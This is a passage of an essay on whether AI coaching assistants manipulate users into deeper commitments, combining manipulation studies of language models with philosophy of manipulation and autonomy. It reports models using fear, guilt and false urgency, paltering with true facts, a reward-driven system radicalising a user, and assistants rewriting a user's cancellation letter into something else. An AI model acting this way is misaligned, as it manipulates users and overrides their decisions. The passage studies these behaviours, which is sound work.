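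*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to deepening. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. People rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A person who moved from 60 to 90, for example, had strengthened a belief they already held.

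The researchers compared three groups. The first talked to an assistant that had a hidden goal of persuading them and was told to use manipulative tactics. The second talked to an assistant that also had a hidden goal but wasn't told to use manipulative tactics, and was told not to deceive people. The third read cards that favoured one side.

On public policy, both assistants strengthened people's beliefs more often than the cards did. They also led more people to agree to sign a petition, but not significantly more to donate money. The instructions to manipulate made no detectable difference to these results. They did make a difference on investments, where the assistant with the instructions strengthened beliefs most often. On supplements, the assistant without the instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Results from India also differed from those in Britain and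 the United States in most comparisons. We therefore can't infer much about running or religion from a test on policy.

Akbulut and colleagues also counted eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies from the assistant instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the assistant without that instruction. Both assistants had a hidden goal, so neither figure estimates how often these tactics appear in ordinary use. Across the studies, assistants that used the tactics more often weren't consistently more successful.

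Praise is not one of the eight tactics, so someone could praise Colin's running every day and pass this test. However, a reminder that his streak is about to end might count as false urgency.

### When the user wants to change direction

An assistant can also strengthen a commitment by making it harder to drop. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that hold users to an earlier direction after the users have changed their minds. This is nearly the opposite of sycophancy, because the assistant gives too much weight to what it has learned about the user and too little to what the user now wants.

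Yang first tested six models. In one test, each model spent ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee, and the executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the discussion. The models produced a usable message in 197 of 270 cases, ranging from 4 of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all 45 for GPT-5.5. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier discussion, they wrote every message, which suggests that the discussion caused the resistance.

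In another test, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model carried out this decision in only 9 of 90 replies. In 36 others, it wrote an email but changed the decision, for example to a delay.

Yang then tested how people respond, using an imaginary investment and replies written in advance. Each of 360 people worked with an assistant on a letter supporting a start-up. Later in the story, they withdrew their investment and asked for a cancellation letter. The table shows what happened after each of six replies from the assistant.

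| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent the cancellation letter | Finally preferred to suspend the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier work | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision without details of the earlier work | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
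| Questioned the decision using the user's own main reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

The altered letter changed what people did, but those who received it rated the assistant no higher on eagerness to change their minds than those who received the letter they had asked for. Of the 45 people who sent the altered letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The assistant also made people less likely to send the cancellation just by asking permission to give an opinion.

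These percentages probably overstate what would happen if people cared about the decision. The investment was imaginary, people could not edit the letter themselves, and many of them can't have been firmly decided, since 43.3 percent ended up preferring suspension even when the assistant simply did as they asked.

Still, Colin could face something similar if he tires of running and asks for help withdrawing from a race. His assistant might write a message that moves his entry to next year instead, or first remind him of what he said about his streak. The reminder would be different if he had asked the assistant in advance to talk him out of quitting. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted.

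### What a suitable trial would measure

These studies do not test whether an assistant deepens an ordinary hobby, a fitness habit, a collection or a religious practice. The nearest evidence on fitness is Lee's account of his own training, and the evidence on religion comes from users who thought they were prophets. Some measures also cover only the assistant's behavior. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, for example, includes a questionnaire on how closely people think a chatbot's replies reflect their own political views. The answers can show that a chatbot mirrors its user, but not that the user's views have grown stronger.

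A year-long randomised trial comparing an assistant that raises targets automatically with one that raises them only on request would come closer. The first assistant should also praise every run, as Colin's did. A third group should get only a printed plan, so that the researchers could tell whether one assistant had deepened people's commitment or the other had dampened it. All three groups would need the same advice about injury, because withholding it would be wrong.

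The researchers would first need to check that people noticed the difference between the assistants. They could use *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), on which people rate a chatbot's uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In a test with chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, the ratings differed by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement but by only 0.46 for excitement. Excitement may be more relevant to Colin, whose assistant cheered him on more than it agreed with his opinions.

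Every few months, the researchers would measure how much time and money people spent on running, what they had given up for it, and how strongly they identified as runners. They would also use the passion scale and record injuries, sleep and time with friends. Near the end, they could ask everyone to take a week off and see who found it hard. They could then withdraw the assistants and check again months later, to distinguish commitment to running from dependence on the program.

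The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. If d is 0.2, close to the effect that Conlon and Schwardmann found, n is 392. If 40 percent of people stop answering the surveys, each group must start with about 650, or nearly 2,000 in total. This is more than Conlon and Schwardmann recruited but far fewer than Akbulut and colleagues did.

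The trial should keep surveying people who give up running. Otherwise, an assistant could seem to deepen commitment just by driving away everyone with a mild interest.

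## Tests of the influence used on the user

A trial like this could show that an assistant had deepened Colin's commitment, but not that it had manipulated him. That depends on what makes an influence manipulative. Philosophers disagree about whether it is what the person could notice, what happened to their thinking, how hard the influence was to resist, or how the influencer chose it.

Many examples of manipulation involve turning someone away from what they were going to do. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes the political theorist Robert Goodin's view that manipulation is deceptive and goes against a person's "putative will", meaning what they would have chosen without it. Colin was going to run anyway, but he may still have a complaint if someone misled him into running every day. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) explicitly includes attempts to strengthen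 a belief the other person already holds. Breakey thinks manipulation is usually easier in these cases because the conversation looks cooperative.

### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly. The main argument for this definition is that people can't question an influence they can't see. If an app tries ten wordings of a reminder and sends Colin the one that works best at getting people like him out of the door, he has no chance to ask whether the wording should matter to him. But some manipulation is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides neither the nagging nor its purpose.

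Noggle's early account, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. On this account, Iago manipulates Othello by leading him into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. Anne Barnhill adds that the faults are typically not in the target's interest. Other philosophers judge the faults by objective standards, so a coach who sincerely but wrongly believed that daily running was harmless could still manipulate someone by convincing them of it.

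Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a counterexample to the trickery account. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Carola may understand the situation perfectly and feel only the alarm it warrants.

Mark's threat fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor, who has neither persuaded nor forced them. But as a complete definition, this view leaves out Iago, who can mislead Othello without pressing him to do anything. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

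Noggle's 2025 mistake account is meant to explain both trickery and pressure. Trickery leads people into a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads them to act against their own judgment of what is best (akrasia). If Colin decides that he should rest but runs anyway because he can't stand another reminder, he has made the second kind of mistake. Carola is again a difficult case, because she may sensibly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than risking her husband's safety. If so, she has made no mistake, although Mark still seems to have manipulated her.

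### Whether the influence respects reasons

Influence can also be manipulative when the person being influenced reasons well. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes someone who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends that time winning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. They then have to leave the country and never tell the lie. You reasoned well throughout, but if you later read about the plan in their journal, you could fairly conclude that they had been manipulating you.

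Moti Gorin has since defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The person in his example gave good reasons only because they worked, and would have given bad ones if those had worked better. The definition may be too broad. People dress up for job interviews to make a good impression, even when their clothes have little to do with how well they would do the job, and few people would call that manipulation.

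Massimo Renzo's account is stricter. A manipulator must intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The person still reasons, but the manipulator uses that reasoning for the manipulator's own purposes. This helps explain why people can feel used even when they made the choice themselves. But the journal example is a problem for Renzo too, because the sound advice didn't interfere with your reasoning. He could reply that you didn't know about the planned lie, which was an important fact. Gorin anticipates this reply and points out that the lie was never going to happen, so it gave you no reason to withhold your trust.

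Klenk thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend, and that manipulation is a kind of negligence. In his view, manipulators choose how to influence someone without trying to help that person see their reasons. One of his examples is a well-meaning cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students are most likely to take it, but doesn't care whether they see any reason to eat it. This account covers careless manipulators as well as scheming ones, but it also seems to cover someone who comforts a crying friend with whatever soothes them. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, accept that such comforting is arguably manipulative but say it is fine.

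In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that manipulation can be strictly defined. He argues that rational persuasion is too interwoven with other kinds of influence for us to identify manipulation by contrasting them. He thinks that calling an influence manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a machine. How well this description fits depends on features such as whether the influence is hard to see through, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, has unwanted effects or departs from what people expect in the situation. None of these is necessary, and manipulation differs from other influence only by degree. This view suits a long relationship with an assistant, in which no single message may be very bad. The drawback is that Cohen counts many harmless things as manipulation, such as easing a nervous person's insecurities, whereas people normally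 use the word to criticise.

### Five moves by a running coach

To compare these accounts without yet asking whether a machine can have intentions, suppose that Colin has a human coach called Dana. She wants her clients to run more, and she sends whatever has kept earlier clients running, without asking whether Colin has good reason to do more. One month she does five things:

- She tells him true facts about the benefits of longer runs and deliberately leaves out injuries.
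- She praises every run warmly and is curt when he rests.
- She calls him "a real runner".
- She proposes a longer run for Sunday.
- She warns him that his 200-day streak will end at midnight.

The table shows which of these moves count as manipulation on each account.

| Account | Selective truth | Praise | "A real runner" | Harder next step | Streak warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | If he can't easily notice the pattern | If he can't easily notice its effect | No | No |
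| Trickery | Yes | If she exaggerates | If she thinks it is untrue | If she thinks it is unsafe | If she makes a day off seem worse than it is |
| Pressure | No | Yes, because she is curt when he rests | If he must keep running to deserve the name | No, unless she insists | Yes |
| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Yes | If it misleads him | If it misleads him | If it misleads him about his fitness | If he runs against his own judgment |
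| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Yes | If she means to drown out his doubts | If she means to drown out his doubts | No | If she means to distract him from reasons to rest |
| Negligence (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matter of degree (Cohen) | Strongly | Moderately | Slightly | Slightly | Fairly strongly |

Selective truth counts as manipulation on every account except the pressure account. Proposing a harder next step is the least suspicious move, since it is a large part of a coach's job. Gorin and Klenk count it as manipulation only because of how Dana chose the step. They would have no objection if she had proposed the same run because Colin's training had prepared him for it. An observer who saw only her messages therefore couldn't apply their accounts.

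The accounts disagree most about the streak warning. Dana states a fact openly, so anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden has to conclude that she isn't manipulating Colin. That conclusion seems wrong if the warning works by making him dread midnight. But the warning would be fairly innocent if he had asked for it, much as people set an alarm clock even though they would rather sleep.

Praise can show someone a reason to keep a commitment, or it can substitute for one. If Dana tells Colin that he now runs 5 km three minutes faster than in spring, he learns that his training is working. Warmth that depends on whether he ran is closer to conditioning. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door. Soon he was lecturing from the hallway. Each moment of attention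 was harmless and perhaps even sincere, but together they controlled where he stood.

Akbulut and colleagues, who tested AI models for manipulation, did not include praise among the tactics they counted. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns of conversation, comes closer to covering it. Its categories include gaining trust through excessive catering to the user and increasing anxiety through false pressure. Because the catering must be excessive and the pressure false, accurate praise and a true streak warning could fall outside both categories.

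An identity label is easier to judge when the person hasn't earned it. Suppose someone has bought three watches on impulse and asks an assistant about a fourth. If the assistant replies "you're a real collector", it suggests that buying the watch would fit who she is, when she may only have been bored. Calling Colin a runner is true, because he has trained for a year. The experiments with voters suggest that one such remark may have little effect, but on the trickery account an attempt to mislead someone can be manipulative even if it fails.

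### True information that is all on one side

Dana's selective facts are an example of what Breakey calls rational manipulation. He gives five conditions:

1. The persuader wants the other person to believe something.
2. The persuader sincerely believes it and thinks the evidence supports it.
3. The persuader knows a true fact that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this fact out, for fear that it will mislead the other person.
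5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Dana meets all five conditions if she sincerely thinks longer runs are good for Colin and leaves out the injury figures because she expects him to overreact to them. If she doesn't believe the runs are good for him, she fails the second condition, even though her conduct is worse.

A small calculation shows how much an omission can matter. Suppose there are six independent reasons for Colin to run every day and six against, all equally strong. Each reason in favour multiplies the odds that daily running is right for him by 1.5, and each reason against divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, someone who hears all twelve reasons is still at even odds. Someone who hears only the six in favour, and thinks they have heard everything, arrives at

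1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4

to 1, or about 92 percent confidence. The numbers are invented, but they show how Colin could become nearly certain of something doubtful without hearing anything false or reasoning badly. If he knew that Dana would hide every reason against, her six reasons should move him much less, because she could probably have found six either way.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment with AI models. Researchers told a model to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. This restriction made the model less persuasive, and in some conversations it ended up arguing against the conspiracy as it presented the facts, but people's belief in the conspiracies still rose significantly overall. The researchers distinguish local truth, which is whether each claim is true, from global truth,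 which is whether the conclusion is true. A developer who checks an assistant's statements one by one checks only local truth.

The researchers call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering". *JANUS* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models distort facts in this way. It cites earlier findings that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret them. An assistant could therefore mention running injuries and still play them down, for example by giving exact figures for the benefits and then adding that "some people get hurt".

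Breakey doesn't think every one-sided argument is manipulation. Persuaders may emphasise the evidence they find most important, and a short conversation may leave no room for the rest. But this excuse gets weaker as a discussion gets longer or the same people talk again, and Colin's assistant had a year to present the rest. Putting a fact in the small print doesn't excuse the persuader either, if the purpose is to keep the other person from noticing it.

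The listener's expectations also matter. People know that a salesperson will present one side, so they can discount what they hear or ask someone else. Breakey contrasts this with buying a car from your best friend, who sells cars. You might reasonably expect your friend to put the friendship first and tell you about the car's faults. A general assistant that offers to help with anything seems more like the friend, unless the company that runs it has made a sales role clear. If Ruth asks for five reasons to get out of bed and run, she knows she will get only one side, so an assistant that gives her those reasons isn't manipulating her.

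Breakey argues that rational manipulation is wrong because it disrespects a person's autonomy. It works only if the person doesn't know about it, so they can't consent to it. It also treats them as unable to weigh the evidence and makes their later choices less their own. It can also backfire, because the person may abandon the belief when they learn the missing fact. If Colin first hears about overuse injuries from a physiotherapist, he may give up running, or stop trusting sound advice from the source that didn't mention them.

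Someone could object that Colin is an adult and could have looked up the risks. Breakey replies that people don't know what information they're missing, especially when a persuader seems frank and well informed. He makes an exception for facts the persuader knows the other person already has. If Colin has told his assistant what his doctor said about shin splints, the assistant doesn't need to repeat it in every message.

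### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Breakey's fourth condition requires a deliberate omission. Dana meets it, but Colin's assistant may not have decided to leave anything out. Perhaps Colin never asked about injuries, and they didn't come up in the assistant's cheerful replies to his cheerful questions.

Jongepier and Klenk discuss an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron in which someone apologises for having manipulated you, but adds that they didn't mean to and didn't realise they were doing it. The apology sounds odd, which seems to make intention essential to manipulation. But manipulators may not be fully aware of their intentions. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. She seems to be making them feel guilty this way, although she doesn't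 consciously intend to. Joan has a mind in which an unadmitted aim could exist, but it is less clear what would play that part in an AI assistant.

One answer is to look for the intention in the company. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI systems can't lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. But the organisations that deploy these systems have interests and may know the truth, and this holds even if models know things too. If a product team writes the streak warning and schedules it for nine each evening, the team is responsible for it, just as Dana is for hers. This answer works less well for a reply the assistant composes in month six, which nobody at the company wrote or foresaw.

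Training could explain such a reply. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models become indifferent to truth, though not malicious, when training rewards them for satisfying users without checking whether the models' claims are well founded. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a simpler case, in which an algorithm tries different notifications and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could end up with messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. But knowing how a tactic arose doesn't tell us whether it is manipulation, and Colin can't hold a selection process responsible.

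A third answer is to look for aims in the model's behaviour. A system has an aim in this functional sense if it adjusts its behaviour in whatever way brings about a certain result. To test for one, researchers could give an assistant two runners with identical histories, except that one has said that injury statistics would make him quit. If the assistant leaves out the statistics only for that runner, across many versions of the conversation, the omission seems to depend on the effect it will have. That is close to what Dana does, whether or not the model has experiences. If the assistant leaves them out for both runners, it may just be giving incomplete advice.

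In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist to get a higher score, which shows why training could produce such an aim. Researchers who found this pattern would still need to check its source, because an instruction from the company could also produce it. Some philosophers would also say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence only resembles manipulation.

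Klenk's negligence account doesn't require us to find a hidden aim. We can ask whether anyone chose the streak warning because it would help users see their reasons, or only because it brought them back to the app. But negligence usually implies someone who could and should have taken care, which is why we don't call a thermostat negligent when it overheats a room. If assistants can't take care in this sense, the negligence belongs to the developer, who should have tested for one-sided replies before release. A developer's negligence is much easier to show than an intention to mislead, but the account may not cover a developer who tested carefully and still missed the problem.

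The functional test and the negligence test can be used together, since the first helps establish what the assistant is doing and the second helps establish who should have prevented it. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify what made people complain of manipulation, and ask whether it is a problem, than to agree on a definition. In Colin's case, whether the influence counts as manipulation may matter less than the fact that he wasn't told about the risk of injury, which he needed to know even if nobody meant to keep it from him.

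### When encouragement becomes exploitation

People often suspect manipulation because a company profits when users become more committed. Part of this worry is about exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability for another's gain. Exploitation and manipulation can occur separately. A shop that triples the price of water after a flood exploits its customers but doesn't manipulate them. The cafeteria manager arguably does manipulate the students, but this isn't exploitation because the students are the ones who benefit. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen likewise denies that all manipulation involves exploitation.

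Manipulation often uses a vulnerability, though. The philosopher Joel Rudinow held that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness they think will make it hard to resist. If running is the one thing Colin thinks he does well, the threat of a lost streak may affect him far more than it would Ruth. A streak can also create a vulnerability, because each day's run gives the runner more to lose.

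Suppose a charity and a company each run a coaching assistant, and both send Colin the same message: "You've run comfortably for a month. Try 6 km on Sunday?" The company earns more when he stays subscribed. If the advice is sound and the company chose it for that reason, its profit doesn't make the message manipulative. A running shop also profits when it recommends shoes that fit. If the charity frightens Colin about his streak for the sake of his health, it may be manipulating him even though it makes no profit. Renzo argues that manipulating people for their own good imposes an end on them instead of leaving them free to choose.

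Identical words can differ morally because of how someone chose them, though encouragement doesn't become manipulative simply because it serves the company. In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She argues persuasively for whichever other policies are most popular, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were the right ones. A sincere candidate could have given the same speeches without manipulating anyone. Similarly, a company could manipulate Colin with good advice if it chose the advice only because it kept him subscribed, and would have given bad advice had that worked better.

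The company's priorities are clearest when its interests conflict with Colin's. Suppose he reports a sore shin. Rest would be better for him, but a run would keep him opening the app. If the assistant recommends a week off, the company's profit from its earlier encouragement looks like a side effect. If it suggests "just an easy 2 km to keep the streak alive", it has put keeping his subscription ahead of his health. If it did this mainly with users who have said that running is all they have, there would be a strong case for calling it exploitation.

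Disclosing the company's interest would help with some tactics more than others. If Colin knows that the assistant makes money from his subscription, he can treat its one-sided facts as he would a salesperson's. But knowing this may not make it easier for him to lose a 200-day streak. Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship suggests another reason disclosure may not be enough. If the company invited Colin to rely on the assistant as a coach, a line about revenue in the terms of service doesn't release the company from what people expect of a coach.

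The size of a commitment also doesn't establish exploitation. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports Sarah Skwire's complaint about critics of advertising who call sales practices manipulative because they lead consumers to make choices the critics consider irrational. She thinks this shows contempt for the decisions of people poorer than the critics. Someone who finds it absurd to run 200 days in a row or own forty watches would still have to identify a vulnerability and show that the company took unfair advantage of it.

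## Tests of whether the resulting commitment is the user's own

Colin may have a fair complaint about his assistant, and his love of running may still be his own. Plenty of pianists had a bullying teacher and still wouldn't give up the piano. Judging the assistant's influence therefore doesn't settle whether the commitment is Colin's own.

Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as living by reasons and motives they take as their own, not by ones that manipulation or other distorting forces produced. Someone can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who manages the rest of her life well but can't give up cigarettes. Nobody doubts that Colin is autonomous in general, so the question is whether his commitment to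 running every day is his own.

### Wanting to want it

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argues that people differ from other animals in having wishes about which of their desires should move them. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as go for a run. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular first-order desire be the one you act on. Wanting to have a desire without wanting to act on it is not a second-order volition. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but he doesn't want to take the drug.

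Frankfurt describes three addicts who all give in to the same craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. None of them can stop, yet Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the desire his own. Colin is glad that he runs and would be sorry to lose his enthusiasm, so on this account his running is his own. It wouldn't be if he made himself go out at eleven at night while wishing he didn't care about his streak.

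Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also asks whether people identify with what motivates them, but he adds constraints on how they come to identify with it. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his later wording, which rules out influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". She argues that the two conditions together are still not enough for autonomy. The word "alien" also leaves open whether a year of praise and targets counts as such an influence in Colin's case.

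Identifying with a desire can mean admitting that it is part of you or approving of it. Colin might admit that needing the streak is part of him, but this shows very little, since an addict might admit to a craving in the same way. Requiring him to approve of the need is too strict, because people disapprove of many things that are plainly theirs. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister discusses people who act authentically while feeling alienated from what they do, and argues that endorsement comes in two distinct forms. A runner who finds her own hobby slightly ridiculous may be one of these people, and her embarrassment doesn't indicate that someone else caused her to take it up.

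*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* rejects tests based on reflection and says that people are autonomous when their actions flow from their substantive commitments. This account suits the many people who never examine their hobbies. It can't help much with Colin, though, because his actions clearly flow from his commitment, and we are asking whether that commitment is his own.

### How the person came to want it

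Frankfurt later wrote that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, it "does not matter how he got that way" for moral responsibility. Mele (2025) quotes this line in *Moral Responsibility* to dispute it. Frankfurt had earlier considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted. He thought the addict and the other person might both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light are both fully responsible for turning it on. So even if Colin's running is entirely his own, that doesn't excuse a company that set out to hook him.

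In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman thinks the history matters. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, she isn't autonomous with respect to it. The test concerns her attitude to the trait in light of its history, not to the history alone, so someone who thinks her parents were too strict may still accept the person she became.

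For Christman, a person is alienated from a trait when they feel bad about it, feel confined by it as if by an outside force, act on it half-heartedly and want to be rid of it. Passing regret is not enough. Avoiding alienation is therefore easier than endorsing something wholeheartedly. The test is also hypothetical, since it depends on how Colin would feel if he reflected, whether or not he ever does.

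Christman's earlier version, as described in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), depends instead on whether the person resisted the desire as it developed, or would have resisted if they had paid attention. The person's self-reflection must be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. For a gradual change, the result may depend on how much of the process the person looks at. Colin noticed every new target and resisted none, but he might well have resisted if he had seen in week one how far the targets would rise over the year.

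### Whether the influence went round the person's judgment

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells the case used in Alfred Mele's best-known argument against Frankfurt. Beth has worked for years to become a kind person. One night a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who has worked just as hard at being cruel. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, thinks it over, finds that she fully approves of the desire, and kills him. She satisfies Frankfurt's conditions, but many people feel that she didn't act freely. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* summarises the bypassing view, which holds that part of the problem is that she acquired her new attitudes in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mind.

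Mele turns this into a condition under which people are not responsible for an action. Their old values, for which they were responsible, ruled out even wanting to do it. Then someone suddenly and radically changed those values without their consent, and the new values either left them unable to choose otherwise or supplied their only motive for choosing otherwise. Very little of this applies to Colin, who already liked running, asked for each plan, and changed over a year. But Mele describes only one way of losing responsibility, so not meeting his condition doesn't prove that a commitment is your own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cases like Beth's global manipulation, and notes that few philosophers have explored whether everyday manipulation does something similar on a smaller scale.

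The idea of bypassing is still useful for judging single steps. When the assistant explains why easy runs build endurance, Colin can check the explanation and reject it. A midnight countdown is harder to classify, because he can see it and think about it, but the dread it causes may still influence him.

Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that none of us chose the character we started with, so if unchosen influences made us unfree, nobody could become free. He draws on a Greg Egan story in which Mark, whose brain is damaged, receives a neural network built from the records of four thousand dead men and then adjusts his tastes with software. Mark worries that his choices aren't really his, but comes to think that everyone has to build a life from an inheritance they didn't choose. Cyr's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a commitment must be free of outside influence. It is less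 convincing about Beth, who, unlike a small child, already had values of her own. Colin also already valued other things, including dinners with his friends, and it matters whether he weighed them against running or just stopped thinking about them.

### Standing and options

In relational theories, autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) distinguishes causal versions, in which relationships help or hinder people in developing and using their autonomy, from constitutive versions, in which a person's social position is part of what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes one proposal that people need enough self-respect and self-trust to form their own point of view. An assistant could weaken these without pushing the user toward anything in particular. If it has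 decided Colin's distance every day for a year, he may no longer trust his own sense of whether his legs are tired.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) list signs of risk that an observer could find in a conversation. Users whose autonomy is at risk may hand over important choices or keep asking for confirmation. Users at risk from attachment may declare the relationship exclusive or become distressed when the system is unavailable. Xu and colleagues stress that kind words that comfort one user can trap another. They propose the signs as a guide for designers and have not tested how well they work.

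Other people shape us all the time, so there is no uninfluenced version of Colin to compare him with. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) starts from this view of the self and points out that AI assistants are unusual in having no position of their own apart from the user's. A friend from the running club influences Colin too, but the friend has a family, gets bored with talk about split times and wants to go for a curry, which reminds Colin that there are other things to care about.

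The stronger relational theories hold that a person needs a wide range of options to be autonomous. This implies that someone who freely enters a strict religious order loses autonomy by doing so, however carefully they chose. Critics object that this reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. When judging deepened commitments, it seems safer to treat lost options as a reason to look more closely at how the person lost them.

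### When the influence has shaped the judge

Most of these tests rely at some point on what the person thinks, or would think, about their commitment, but deepening the commitment changes the standards they judge it by. By month twelve, Colin values discipline more than he used to, spends his time with runners and thinks of rest days as weakness. When he approves of his running, he is using standards he acquired through running, and perhaps from the assistant.

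This is a version of an old objection to Frankfurt. Someone who manipulates a person's desires may also taint the person's judgments about those desires. We could check those judgments against still higher ones, but the same doubt would apply at every level. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment ends the series, because it "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. That may be true of how committed people feel, but deepening a commitment makes it more decisive. An assistant that made Colin more committed would therefore also make him more certain that the matter was closed.

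A calculation with invented numbers shows how little his approval may tell us. Suppose that after a year, 95 percent of people whose commitment is their own approve of it, and so do 90 percent of people whose commitment is mainly the product of influence. If we start from even odds, Colin's approval raises the probability that his commitment is his own to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

If he disapproved, the probability would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 0.33. On these numbers, regret is much more informative than gladness.

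### Asking the earlier self

Putting the question to Colin as he was in week one would avoid the assistant's influence, but he couldn't run 3 km then and had little idea what he would be accepting or refusing. Ruth would probably have laughed in her first week at the thought of training every day, and it would be odd to conclude that her running isn't hers. Giving the earlier self a veto also leads to the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn about, in which a system holds people to preferences they have good reason to outgrow.

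The earlier self is a better judge of an assistant's methods than of the commitment they lead to. On the first day, a beginner can say whether he wants an assistant to push him, count the days he runs or wait until he asks, without knowing what running will come to mean to him. If Colin had said "no streaks, they make me miserable" and the assistant had started one anyway, his delight in the streak a year later wouldn't remove the problem.

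### Showing people how it happened

Christman's test is unusually practical for chat assistants because the conversations are saved. The revolutionary in his example had to recover a suppressed memory, but Colin could read the year's messages in an afternoon and see who proposed each increase, what happened when he mentioned being tired, and how the assistant's tone changed when he rested.

The log would still omit the injury figures that the assistant never mentioned and the developers' reasons for choosing a nightly reminder, so someone would have to add both. Colin would also be reading it after a year of praise. Christman excludes reflection under influences that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little room for questions. A year of compliments is far milder and doesn't guarantee a result, but it could bias his answer. Reading the log after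 a month without the assistant, or with a friend who doesn't run, might reduce that bias.

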